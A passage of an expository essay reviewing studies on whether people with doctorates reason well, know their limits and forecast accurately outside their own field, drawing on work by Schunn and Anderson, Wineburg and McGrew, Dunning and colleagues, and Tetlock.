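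The kind of doctorate is not a good guide to these skills either. Medical students, who were working towards a professional degree, improved more in statistical reasoning than chemists on a research programme did.

However, this study doesn't show that skills transfer very far, because questions about crime rates and school grades are close to what social psychologists work on. The test was also multiple choice, so students didn't have to think of looking up the crime rate in neighbouring cities themselves. And the study covered only two years of training, so chemists may learn more statistics later in their doctorates, when they analyse their own data.

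### Designing research outside one's specialism

The baseball question contains all the information needed to answer it, which is rarely true of a research problem. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, studied which skills researchers keep when they work on a problem outside their specialism. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who had done little or no work on memory, and 30 undergraduates from various subjects.

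Participants had to explain why people remember things better when they spread out their study. One theory was that people link memories to the surroundings in which they form, and that spaced study links them to more varied surroundings. The other was that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets. If something has come up at long intervals, the mind keeps it for longer because it may be needed again after another long interval. Participants had 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer, which gave them realistic results. They could vary six things, including the number of repetitions, the interval between them and the type of memory test.

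Schunn and Anderson divided the undergraduates by their math scores on the SAT, a college admission test, to see whether general ability could explain the differences.

| Measure | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
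| Based a conclusion about a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Average accuracy about the effect of each variable | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard to be informative | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

The visiting psychologists were as good as the memory researchers at the general skills of research. They tested the theories, kept their experiments simple, chose sensible values and were hardly ever misled by small random differences. Many undergraduates did not seem to understand that the experiments were meant to decide between the theories. Undergraduates with high maths scores did only slightly better overall than the others, so mathematical ability does not explain why the psychologists did better than the undergraduates.

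The visiting psychologists did much worse on choices that required knowledge of memory research. For example, memory researchers know that an effect can appear in one type of memory test and vanish in another, so they were more likely to vary the type of test. All four memory researchers discovered that the theory about surroundings was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did, including the visiting psychologists. Good general method therefore did not reliably lead to the right answer, even in a neighbouring specialism where participants could run repeated experiments.

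The groups of psychologists were tiny, and the 17% in the table represents a single person. The psychologists were also successful professors who had held their doctorates for an average of 13 years or more, while none of the undergraduates had taken a course in psychological research methods. The psychologists' skills may therefore have come from their long careers rather than from the doctorate. Some readers will also object that a psychologist working on another psychologist's problem has hardly left the field. Schunn and Anderson reply that social and memory psychologists have different theories, journals and conferences, but concede that the two groups share many methods of analysing data.

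Schunn and Anderson also describe an earlier experiment by Schraagen, published in 1993, with a similar result. Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with Pepsi and another brand. Psychology professors who did not study the senses planned as systematically as those who did, and much more systematically than students. But the specialists who rated the designs thought those by the professors who studied the senses were much better. The other professors' designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons.

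In 1983, Voss and colleagues had compared fields that were further apart. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop production, and to say how they would raise it. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions, chemists, and undergraduates on a course about Soviet domestic policy. Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists, like the undergraduates, spent little time on this and listed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument.

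The chemists' scientific training thus gave them no visible advantage over undergraduates. But the undergraduates were taking a course on Soviet policy, so they may have known more about it than the chemists, who might have compared better with people who had not taken such a course. Voss and colleagues also described how people reasoned and did not test whose plan would have produced more grain. The political scientists may simply have given the kind of answer that political scientists expect.

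Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the necessary skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. A chemist who can break a problem into parts still needs to know what the parts of Soviet agriculture were. The distinction matters to a psychologist, and to a chemist willing to study the subject, since knowledge may be quicker to acquire than skill. It matters less to someone listening to the chemist today, because the advice will be equally poor whether the chemist lacks skill or knowledge.

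### Historians on unfamiliar websites

Historians are trained to ask who wrote a document, and in what circumstances, before they trust it, a skill that looks especially useful outside their own subject. Sam Wineburg found in a 1991 study that historians did this even with documents from periods outside their specialism. By contrast, mathematicians in a 2011 study by Shanahan and colleagues deliberately ignored a paper's author because they thought knowing the author could not help them understand it.

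Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, tested whether the historians' skill works online. They watched ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford first-year students judge live websites. Only one of the fact checkers had a doctorate, and seven had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

One task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task was to assess an article on a website about the minimum wage. The site belonged to a research institute that appeared independent, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created it.

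| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgement of the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judgement of the minimum-wage site before any prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the institute behind that site | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Traced the site to the public relations firm | All | 60% | 40% |

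The fact checkers left an unfamiliar page almost at once and opened new tabs to find out what other people said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call "lateral reading". Most of the historians also left the College's article, but more slowly, and they tended to look for signs of quality within the College's website. Seven of the ten historians saw the article's list of references as one such sign. One historian decided that the article was probably reliable because it cited expert opinion and an expert had written it, but she was relying on the "M.D." after the author's name and had not looked up either the author or the College. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), the journal version of the study, describes the features that misled people, such as official-looking logos and domain names, as easy to manipulate.

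The historians did surprisingly poorly, given that the task required them to ask who was behind a source. Two did ask this at once and worked much like the fact checkers. Some of the others never looked beyond the website, like the students who knew the fortress story but did not use it. Others had the right idea but could not carry it out. One historian searched for the name of the minimum-wage site without quotation marks or useful keywords, got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate, and gave up. Most historians work with printed documents in archives, where an archivist has already recorded where a document came from, but on the web they had to find this out for themselves.

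The task was the fact checkers' ordinary work but outside the historians' specialty. The scoring also rewarded finding out who ran a site, which a historian might consider less important than whether the article's argument was sound. Even so, the historians scored higher on average than students at one of the most selective universities in the United States, although the difference was statistically reliable for only some of the judgements. Their training may have given them an advantage over bright laypeople, but they were far behind the fact checkers.

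Professional habits can also apply to some questions and not others. In a 2016 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, judges with opposed political outlooks tended to agree on how to interpret a law, even when the subject was politically divisive. On disputed questions outside the law, the judges' views followed their politics, much as other people's did. Legal training and practice seem to have taught them to set politics aside when reading a statute, without making them impartial in general.

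### Why methods need knowledge of the subject

General methods carry over well between fields that share them, but they fail where people need knowledge of the subject to apply them. One such method is the rule that a difference between two groups may have a hidden cause. If a study finds that coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, anyone who knows the rule can ask what else is different about coffee drinkers, but they will find the answer only if they know that coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke. Most people could guess this. Few people outside medicine could say how patients who receive one kidney drug tend to differ from patients who receive another, so they could ask the same question but not answer it.

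Science teachers face the same problem when they try to teach critical thinking as a separate skill. A biologist writing for the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) argues that ordinary competence in language and logic does not keep people from "howlers" if they misunderstand important details of a subject. InformalScience's *Comparing novice and expert inquiry* summarises a study in which students with little knowledge of a domain formed hypotheses and experimented in much the same way as more expert groups, but knew too little to develop and test good models.

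Reading skill may carry over no better. Zeitz (1990), in *On the Domain Specificity of Expertise in an Ill-Structured Domain*, found that literary experts outperformed novices on a literary text but not on a scientific one. Both tasks involve interpreting difficult prose, so someone with years of practice might reasonably have expected to do well on either.

Psychologists disagree about how much of expertise is subject knowledge. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter from the US National Academies, holds that experts' extensive knowledge affects what they notice and how they interpret it, and that general abilities and strategies alone don't explain why experts do better. Schunn and Anderson think this view gives too little credit to general skills, at least in science. They point out that much of the research behind it used chess or simple textbook problems, which experts can solve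 by recognising something familiar. Scientists often work on problems that are new to everyone, so they rely less on recognition and more on knowing how to investigate.

If Schunn and Anderson are right, outsiders should be more useful on new questions than on ones a field has already settled. A chemist has little to add to what physicians know about measles, but might help to design a study of a disease that appeared last month. Even on new questions, though, specialists may do better than outsiders, as the memory researchers did in Schunn and Anderson's experiment, which also posed an unsolved problem.

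A listener needs to know which methods a specialist learned to use these findings, and the name of the discipline may not reveal that. Both groups of students at UCLA were studying psychology, but only those in the social branches became better at reasoning about everyday evidence. This result comes from a small sample at one university, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, two people with psychology doctorates from the same department could differ in this skill as much as a psychologist and a chemist.

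## Does a doctorate teach people how little they know about a new subject?

A chemist who knows nothing about Soviet agriculture does little harm if they are aware of their ignorance, because they can ask a specialist or decline to comment. This awareness would also make credentials more useful to listeners. If people with doctorates spoke confidently about other subjects only when they had good reason to, their confidence would be evidence. Writers have long disagreed about whether advanced training makes people more or less aware of the limits of their knowledge.

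### Humility and overreach

The argument that a doctorate teaches humility starts from the experience of doing research. In *The importance of stupidity in scientific research*, the microbiologist Martin Schwartz (2008) contrasts learning what other people discovered with making one's own discoveries. He says, in a passage quoted in Make's *The importance of being stupid* (2009), that researchers can't be sure they are asking the right question or doing the right experiment until they get the result. Someone who has struggled for years to establish one small fact should therefore hesitate to answer another field's question quickly.

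Schwartz himself is writing only about research in one's own field, and he complains that PhD programmes don't make students understand how hard research is. If he is right, some people finish a doctorate without learning this. He also wants students to become comfortable with feeling stupid so that they will go deeper into the unknown, and that comfort might make them more willing to venture into other fields.

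The opposite view, that mastering one subject makes people overconfident about others, is much older. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates finds that craftsmen know things he doesn't, but because they are good at their crafts, they also think themselves wise about the most important matters. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset made a similar complaint about scientists in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930). He called the modern specialist a "learned ignoramus", who knows one tiny corner of the universe well and speaks about politics or art as confidently as if he had studied them.

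The economist Friedrich Hayek put more of the blame on audiences. At the Nobel banquet in 1974, he said the prize gives an economist an authority that nobody in economics ought to have. He warned that the press treats laureates as competent on every social problem, and that they may come to believe it themselves. He suggested that laureates swear an oath not to exceed their competence in public. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning give the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate who championed vitamin C against the view of medical experts.

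Both views assume that caution or confidence carries over from one subject to another. Some students knew the fortress story but did not think to use it on the tumour problem, which is a reason to doubt that caution carries over automatically. A physicist may remember how hard physics was without thinking that immunology might be just as hard.

### What people with doctorates say they know

Many experiments on overconfidence use students or people recruited online. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* (Hansson, Buratti and Allwood, 2017) instead reports two surveys comparing people with PhDs in history, medicine, physics and psychology with students who were mostly new to the same disciplines. In the second survey, 141 PhD holders and 194 students at Swedish universities estimated how much they knew of "everything there is to know"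 in various areas, including things nobody has discovered yet. The PhD holders were 51 years old on average and had about 19 years of research experience.

In their own discipline, the PhD holders claimed to know 26% and the students 16%. The table shows what they claimed about the other three disciplines.

| Respondents' own discipline | Claimed knowledge of the other disciplines, PhD holders | Claimed knowledge of the other disciplines, students |
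|---|---|---|
| History | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Medicine | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Physics | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Psychology | 9.6% | 13.7% |
| All respondents | 8.3% | 9.2% |

None of these differences between PhD holders and students was statistically reliable. The results therefore don't support Ortega's picture of specialists who think they know everything, since the PhD holders claimed no more knowledge of other disciplines than students half their age. They may even have understated what they knew, as most people pick up some history and medicine between the ages of 25 and 51.

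The results don't give much support to the humility view either. Hansson and colleagues tested the saying that the more you know, the more you realise you don't know. PhD holders claimed more knowledge of their own discipline than students did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much humanity knows about each discipline. The PhD holders were somewhat less inclined to agree that scientists can ultimately find the truth, scoring 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with the students' 2.9.

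Physicists, including physics students, thought that people knew less of what there is to know in physics (40%) than in the other disciplines (49%). This fits Collins and Evans's suggestion that uncertainty in a field is easier to see from inside it. But respondents in medicine and psychology hardly distinguished between their own field and the others, and historians rated knowledge in their own field slightly higher.

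Hansson and colleagues did not test whether anyone's estimates were accurate, and it is hard to see how they could have. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey. Filling in a questionnaire is also very different from answering a journalist who assumes a professor will have a view. If Hayek was right that audiences cause the problem, a survey of ordinary researchers would miss most of it.

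### Feeling like an expert

People can be modest about a whole discipline and still bluff about particular things in it. Psychologists use the term *overclaiming* for claiming to know something that does not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming by asking people how well they knew various terms, including some the researchers had invented.

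People who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. This could just mean that some people boast on both measures, so the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist (summary reproduced in Bownds, 2015, *Overclaiming*).

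This experiment is some of the best support for Plato's account of the craftsmen, because success raised people's opinion of themselves and led them to claim more. But the quiz and the invented places were both about geography. Another of the studies found that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject such as biology overclaimed in that subject in particular. A biologist's pride in biology might therefore lead them to claim to recognise an invented enzyme, but not necessarily an invented tax, for which they would also have to feel knowledgeable about economics.

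*Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory education produces "overly expansive self-assessments of knowledge". A specialist who has just read a good textbook on a new subject could be more likely to overestimate their knowledge of it than one who has read nothing.

The 2015 result was about people who felt like experts, whatever their credentials, although the British Psychological Society describes overclaiming as a particular vulnerability of experts. The same researchers later looked at actual knowledge. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic were less likely to overclaim in it. The effect was modest, and it was greatest for people who saw themselves as experts, who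 were otherwise the most prone to overclaim.

Specialists lose this protection outside their field, because it comes from knowing the topic, and they are most at risk if they still feel like experts. Being clever might not help them. Atir and colleagues found that knowledgeable people judged fairly automatically whether they knew a term, while less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate and may have reasoned their way into a false sense of familiarity. Someone with a doctorate is probably good at working out what an unfamiliar technical term should mean, even if the term is made up.

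Feeling like an expert might also make people less willing to listen. Ottati, Price and colleagues proposed in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015) that people who feel expert become more closed-minded because social norms entitle experts to be relatively dogmatic, which they called the "earned dogmatism effect". In one experiment, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge, according to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*. Participants did not need a doctorate, and an easy quiz is a poor substitute for years of research. The effect may also be fragile. When the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018, he found it with only some of the methods of making people feel expert.

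People can easily claim to know a term, but trying to explain something in full quickly reveals gaps. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations and checked whether they were surprised by how little they understood. People with more education accurately judged their understanding of everyday topics but overrated their understanding of topics related to what they had studied.

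The educated participants were accurate on everyday topics and overconfident about their own subject, which is nearly the reverse of what Ortega would predict. Perhaps they remembered having once understood the material and did not notice how much they had forgotten. But as Hansson and colleagues point out, Fisher and Keil counted anyone with a bachelor's degree as formally trained. Active researchers use their knowledge regularly, so they may forget less of it. Everyday topics also differ from other academic fields, where educated people may overrate what they half remember from courses.

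### Confidence inside and outside one's own domain

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. One way to measure it is to ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the true answer nine times out of ten.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, used this method to compare the same people inside and outside a domain they knew. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals to give 90% ranges for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry. Half of the questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of graduate students at the university, and half for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates. In a second experiment, 136 other students looked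 at the percentage questions and predicted how well each group had done.

| How often the 90% ranges contained the true value | In their own domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| What other students expected on the percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

Participants were badly overconfident both inside and outside their domain, and about equally so on the percentage questions. In their own domain, the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, which should have raised the share of ranges that contained the true value, but they also gave narrower ranges, which lowered it again. If knowing a subject halves someone's typical error and they respond by halving the width of their ranges, those ranges will miss the true value just as often as before.

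On the percentage questions, people widened their ranges outside their own domain, so they were at least partly aware of knowing less, but they didn't widen them enough. On the quantity questions, the students didn't do even this. Their ranges for the IT industry were narrower than the professionals' and further from the truth. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students could not make their ranges wide enough because the numbers were so large, averaging over 27 billion for the IT questions and only about 12,000 for the university ones. A specialist may have the same problem in a new field if they don't know which numbers are plausible there.

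The bottom row shows that the students predicted fairly well how often outsiders would be right, but greatly overestimated how often people would be right about their own field.

Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that narrow ranges may not be a sign of overconfidence, because a wider range is more likely to be right but less informative. The population of the United Kingdom is certainly between 1 million and 1 billion, but that range is useless to anyone who wants to know the population. People who give narrow ranges may be trying to be helpful, and may know that they could be wrong. This could explain much of the pattern, but a listener who took "90% sure" literally would still be misled.

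McKenzie and colleagues chose participants by where they worked or studied, not by whether they had a doctorate, and knowing one's university or industry is different from having an academic specialism. Calibration also varies a lot between professions. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* notes that meteorologists tend to be well calibrated about their forecasts, whereas studies have found physicians and lawyers poorly calibrated. Experts who forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic were overconfident, though less so than laypeople.

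Feedback probably explains some of the variation. Kahneman and Klein say that trustworthy intuition requires prompt, clear feedback. Such feedback can also reduce overconfidence, but life rarely provides it, as *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes. Schwartz's failed experiments are a kind of feedback, and they may well teach researchers to be careful about their own topic. A physicist who comments on foreign policy gets much less feedback.

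### Confidence in wrong answers

An expert might be well calibrated on average and still not notice particular mistakes. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested this in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. They identified experts by title or degree and recruited nonexperts online, according to *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* (Dinerstein, 2024), an article for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Participants answered questions on the subject and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) has a 3% chance of being true, which is a common misreading.

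The experts were less overconfident overall than the nonexperts, and more confident in their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. *The Overconfidence Game*, from the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, explains that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right. Dinerstein adds that the experts' better calibration disappeared once Han and Dunning accounted for the difficulty of the questions.

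An expert can be better calibrated overall than a nonexpert but more confident when wrong. In a made-up example, an expert gets 80% of the questions right, and is 90% sure when right and 70% sure when wrong. Their average confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%, which is 6 points higher than their accuracy. A nonexpert gets half the questions right, and is 70% sure when right and 60% sure when wrong. Their average confidence is 65%, which is 15 points higher than their accuracy.

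Suppose the expert then answers questions in a new field with the same average confidence, 80%, but gets only half of them right. They are now overconfident by 30 points, twice as much as the nonexpert. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much confidence specialists lose when they change subjects. Han and Dunning didn't measure this, because they tested people only in their own fields. The PhD holders in Sweden claimed to know about a third as much about other disciplines as about their own, which suggests that specialists do lose a good deal of confidence. But people could claim to know little about a subject and still feel sure of their answer to a particular question about it.

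None of these researchers followed doctoral students through their degrees, so even a clear difference between people with and without doctorates would not show that the doctorate caused it. Modest people may be more likely to enrol, or overconfident people more likely to stay to the end. Lehman and colleagues retested the same graduate students after two years, but they measured reasoning rather than self-knowledge. A similar study could ask new doctoral students factual questions about their own field and an unfamiliar one, record how sure they are of each answer, and repeat the test when they finish. If a doctorate teaches humility, their confidence in wrong answers about the unfamiliar field should fall. The study should also retest people of the same age who had not gone to graduate school, since people may become more cautious anyway.

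### The Dunning–Kruger effect

People often explain overreach by the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999. They tested people on logical reasoning, grammar and humour, and asked them how well they thought they had done. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), low scorers greatly overestimated how well they had done compared with other people, while high scorers slightly underestimated it. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so a person with bad grammar can't see the mistakes in their own sentences. In a passage quoted in *Facing the Facts* (2008), they report that improving people's skills helped them recognise the limits of their abilities.

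If this explanation is right, a doctorate should make people better judges of their own work in the subject they studied. It would not help much in a subject where they lack the skills, and they would be among the low scorers there.

The main objection is that the Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear even when low scorers have no less insight than anyone else. If nobody had any idea how well they did, everyone might guess that they scored better than 60% of people. The bottom quarter, who on average did better than about 12%, would then overestimate themselves by about 48 points. The top quarter, who did better than about 88%, would underestimate themselves by about 28 points. Something similar happens whenever self-estimates only loosely track scores. Luck adds to the problem, because some people at the bottom of a test had a bad day and would do better on another one. Statisticians call this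 regression to the mean. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) accepts this objection and calls the effect largely an artefact, citing Krueger and Mueller (2002).

*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) offers a different explanation. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks, and the same task is harder for someone with less ability. In that study, less able people were more overconfident on all but the easiest tasks. But the paper also cites a 2011 finding by Miller and Geraci that weak students overestimated their results the most but were less sure of their predictions than strong students. They may have suspected that something was wrong.

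Researchers can avoid some of the statistical problems by asking how confident people are in each answer. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports a study that did this. People who did badly on its knowledge test were not especially overconfident. They had fairly low confidence in all their answers, including the correct ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. People who knew more were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

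The two sides disagree about how a physicist would feel when answering questions about vaccines. Kruger and Dunning would expect the physicist to feel sure and be wrong. The later result suggests that the physicist would feel unsure about everything, which is less dangerous for listeners if the physicist admits it. On both accounts, people need to know a subject to tell their good answers from their bad ones, and a physics degree doesn't teach them about vaccines.

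Mars goes further and predicts that specialists will do worse than complete novices in fields that look like their own but work differently, because familiar words and patterns make them overconfident. Mars presents no new experiments to support this theory. The social and developmental psychologists in Schunn and Anderson's study are a mild counterexample, since they did better than undergraduates on a problem about memory, but memory research may not differ from their own work in the way Mars means.

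## How accurate are specialists on questions outside their field?

An overconfident specialist may still be right more often than anyone else, so researchers also need to count right and wrong answers. The largest such count covers forecasts of political and economic events, which are a fair test because forecasters can't look up the answers beforehand and researchers can check them later.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran this study for about twenty years and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The magazine article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that he had been struck by how often renowned experts contradicted one another and how little counterarguments moved them. He recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them for predictions inside and outside their areas of expertise, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing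 Game*. They typically had a doctorate and averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties.

### Three outcomes and two scores

According to Jason Collins's book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question in Tetlock's study offered three possible outcomes. Participants rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

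Accounts of the study differ widely on the number of forecasts. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361, whereas Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives about 28,000. The totals probably measure different things. The larger figure is the number of probability estimates, and a question with three outcomes needs three of them. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, which is close to the smaller total. The match is not exact, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the number at about 29,000.

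Tetlock scored participants on calibration and on *discrimination*, which is how well a person separates the outcomes that happen from those that don't. Suppose two people each judge 100 possible outcomes, and half of them happen. The first person says 50% every time. The second says 80% for 50 of the outcomes, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second shows any discrimination, because the outcomes they rated more likely happened more often.

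Tetlock compared his experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that throws darts at the answers and so gives each of three outcomes a probability of one-third. The chimp can't tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but it is well calibrated if each kind of outcome happens about a third of the time. A person with some knowledge can therefore score worse than the chimp by being too sure. Tetlock's experts were too sure. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

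### Experts, dilettantes and undergraduates

The table compares the other forecasters with the average expert who was forecasting within their own specialty.

| Forecaster | Method | Accuracy compared with the average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | Patterns estimated from past data | Much better |
| Simple extrapolation rules | More of the same | Slightly better |
| Experts outside their specialty | Own judgement | About the same |
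| The chimp | One-third for every outcome | Slightly worse |
| Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley | Own judgement | Far worse |

The third row is the most relevant to credentials. Experts forecasting outside their specialty, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", were no less accurate than the specialists. Louis Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of the book, that specialists were not significantly more reliable about the region they studied. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Expert Political Judgment* (2009), it also made "virtually no difference whether participants had doctorates".

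Tetlock's dilettantes matched the specialists, but the specialists were barely better than chance, so matching them shows little skill. The result is therefore weak grounds for a political scientist who specialises in one region to comment on any other. The dilettantes were also forecasting on subjects close to their own. Participants were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, whose work involved some forecasting, and most of them probably followed world news closely, so we can infer little from Tetlock's results about how a chemist would have done.

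The undergraduates were the closest group in the study to ordinary laypeople, and they did worse than random guessing. They attended one of the best universities in the United States, so intelligence alone was evidently not enough. Their poor result doesn't show that a doctorate improves accuracy, because they also differed from the experts in age, experience and knowledge of politics, and among the experts a doctorate made little difference. Gardner and Tetlock's explanation is that knowledge helps at first but soon stops helping. They place the turning point near the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine, and think that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add almost nothing beyond it.

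Extra knowledge may even do some harm. In a review of Tetlock's book for an investment website, Steve LeCompte notes that everyone overestimated the probability of change, and that specialists did so more than dilettantes. Another of Tetlock's exercises suggests why. He asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, a live question around the time of Quebec's referendum on separation, then divided the question into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their totals averaged 1.58. Imagining how something could happen makes it seem more likely. This effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes, perhaps because someone who knows Quebec's politics well can think of more ways for Canada to break up.

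### Foxes, hedgehogs and television

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's contrast between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects and often called events "certain" or "impossible". Foxes combined several approaches, looked for objections and talked about probabilities. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination, and they learned more from their mistakes. When an event surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given their earlier forecasts, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

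Hedgehogs resemble specialists who apply a favourite method to a new field, but they also forecast poorly within their own specialties. Their long-range forecasts there were particularly weak, possibly because they had more material with which to defend their big idea. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. The public usually misses the benefit of this averaging because it hears from one hedgehog at a time.

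LeCompte also reports that people who forecast well within their specialty forecast well outside it. So some people in Tetlock's study had a forecasting skill that carried over between subjects, even though subject knowledge helped little. Having a doctorate did not predict who had this skill.

Tetlock found that the more prominent experts were in the media, the more overconfident they were. He thinks producers choose them for this overconfidence. Suppose one guest predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and has a gripping story to explain it, while another lists forces for and against and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The first gets invited, even though the second is usually the better forecaster. Fame may also make experts less accurate, but Tetlock's correlation doesn't show this, because selection by producers would be enough to create it.

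### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but argued in a 2005 Econlib post that Tetlock had underestimated experts. According to the book's appendix, questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argues that experts find a question dumb when they all agree on the answer, so the test excludes most of what a field knows and keeps what it still disputes. He accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but thinks this doesn't cast doubt on their field's core findings.

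Caplan's second post, from 2007, adds that the questions were "too easy for chimps". Tetlock divided the possible answers into three reasonable categories, so even a random guess could not be absurd. On an open question about next year's growth rate, an economist would give a reasonable answer, while a random guess would be ridiculous, such as a million per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the first post that this was a fine hypothesis and he hoped someone would test it. Caplan is probably right that experts would beat the chimp on easier questions, but Jason Collins points out that the chimp was never the most sensible comparison. Simple extrapolation rules also did better than the experts, and such a rule would get most easy questions right too, since most things stay the same from one year to the next. Easier questions would therefore raise the experts' scores but might not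 put them ahead of the rule.

Caplan raised his objection to defend experts against the public, but it matters just as much for the comparison between specialists and outsiders. Adding questions that are easy for anyone who follows the news, such as whether Switzerland will invade France, would help both groups equally. Specialists would gain much more from questions that are easy only for them, such as what most economists would expect a price ceiling to do to the supply of rented housing. The finding that specialists had no advantage in their own field may therefore depend on a choice of questions that left out much of what only specialists know.

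The conditions of the study may also explain some of the experts' failure. They were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, with no reputation at stake. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, add that the experts had no training in probability, no incentive to be accurate and little clear feedback. The competition, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, provided more training, incentives and feedback. Its 2,860 forecasters, recruited through professional societies, science blogs and similar channels, made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions over three years. Overall they were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. In teams of trained forecasters, it fell to 1 point.

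So a brief course and regular scoring can provide much of the accuracy that long experience in a specialty did not. It is less clear how far such training carries over to other subjects. Tetlock, who also worked on the competition, said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* that someone who becomes well calibrated about poker hands will improve only modestly at judging the weather or interest rates.

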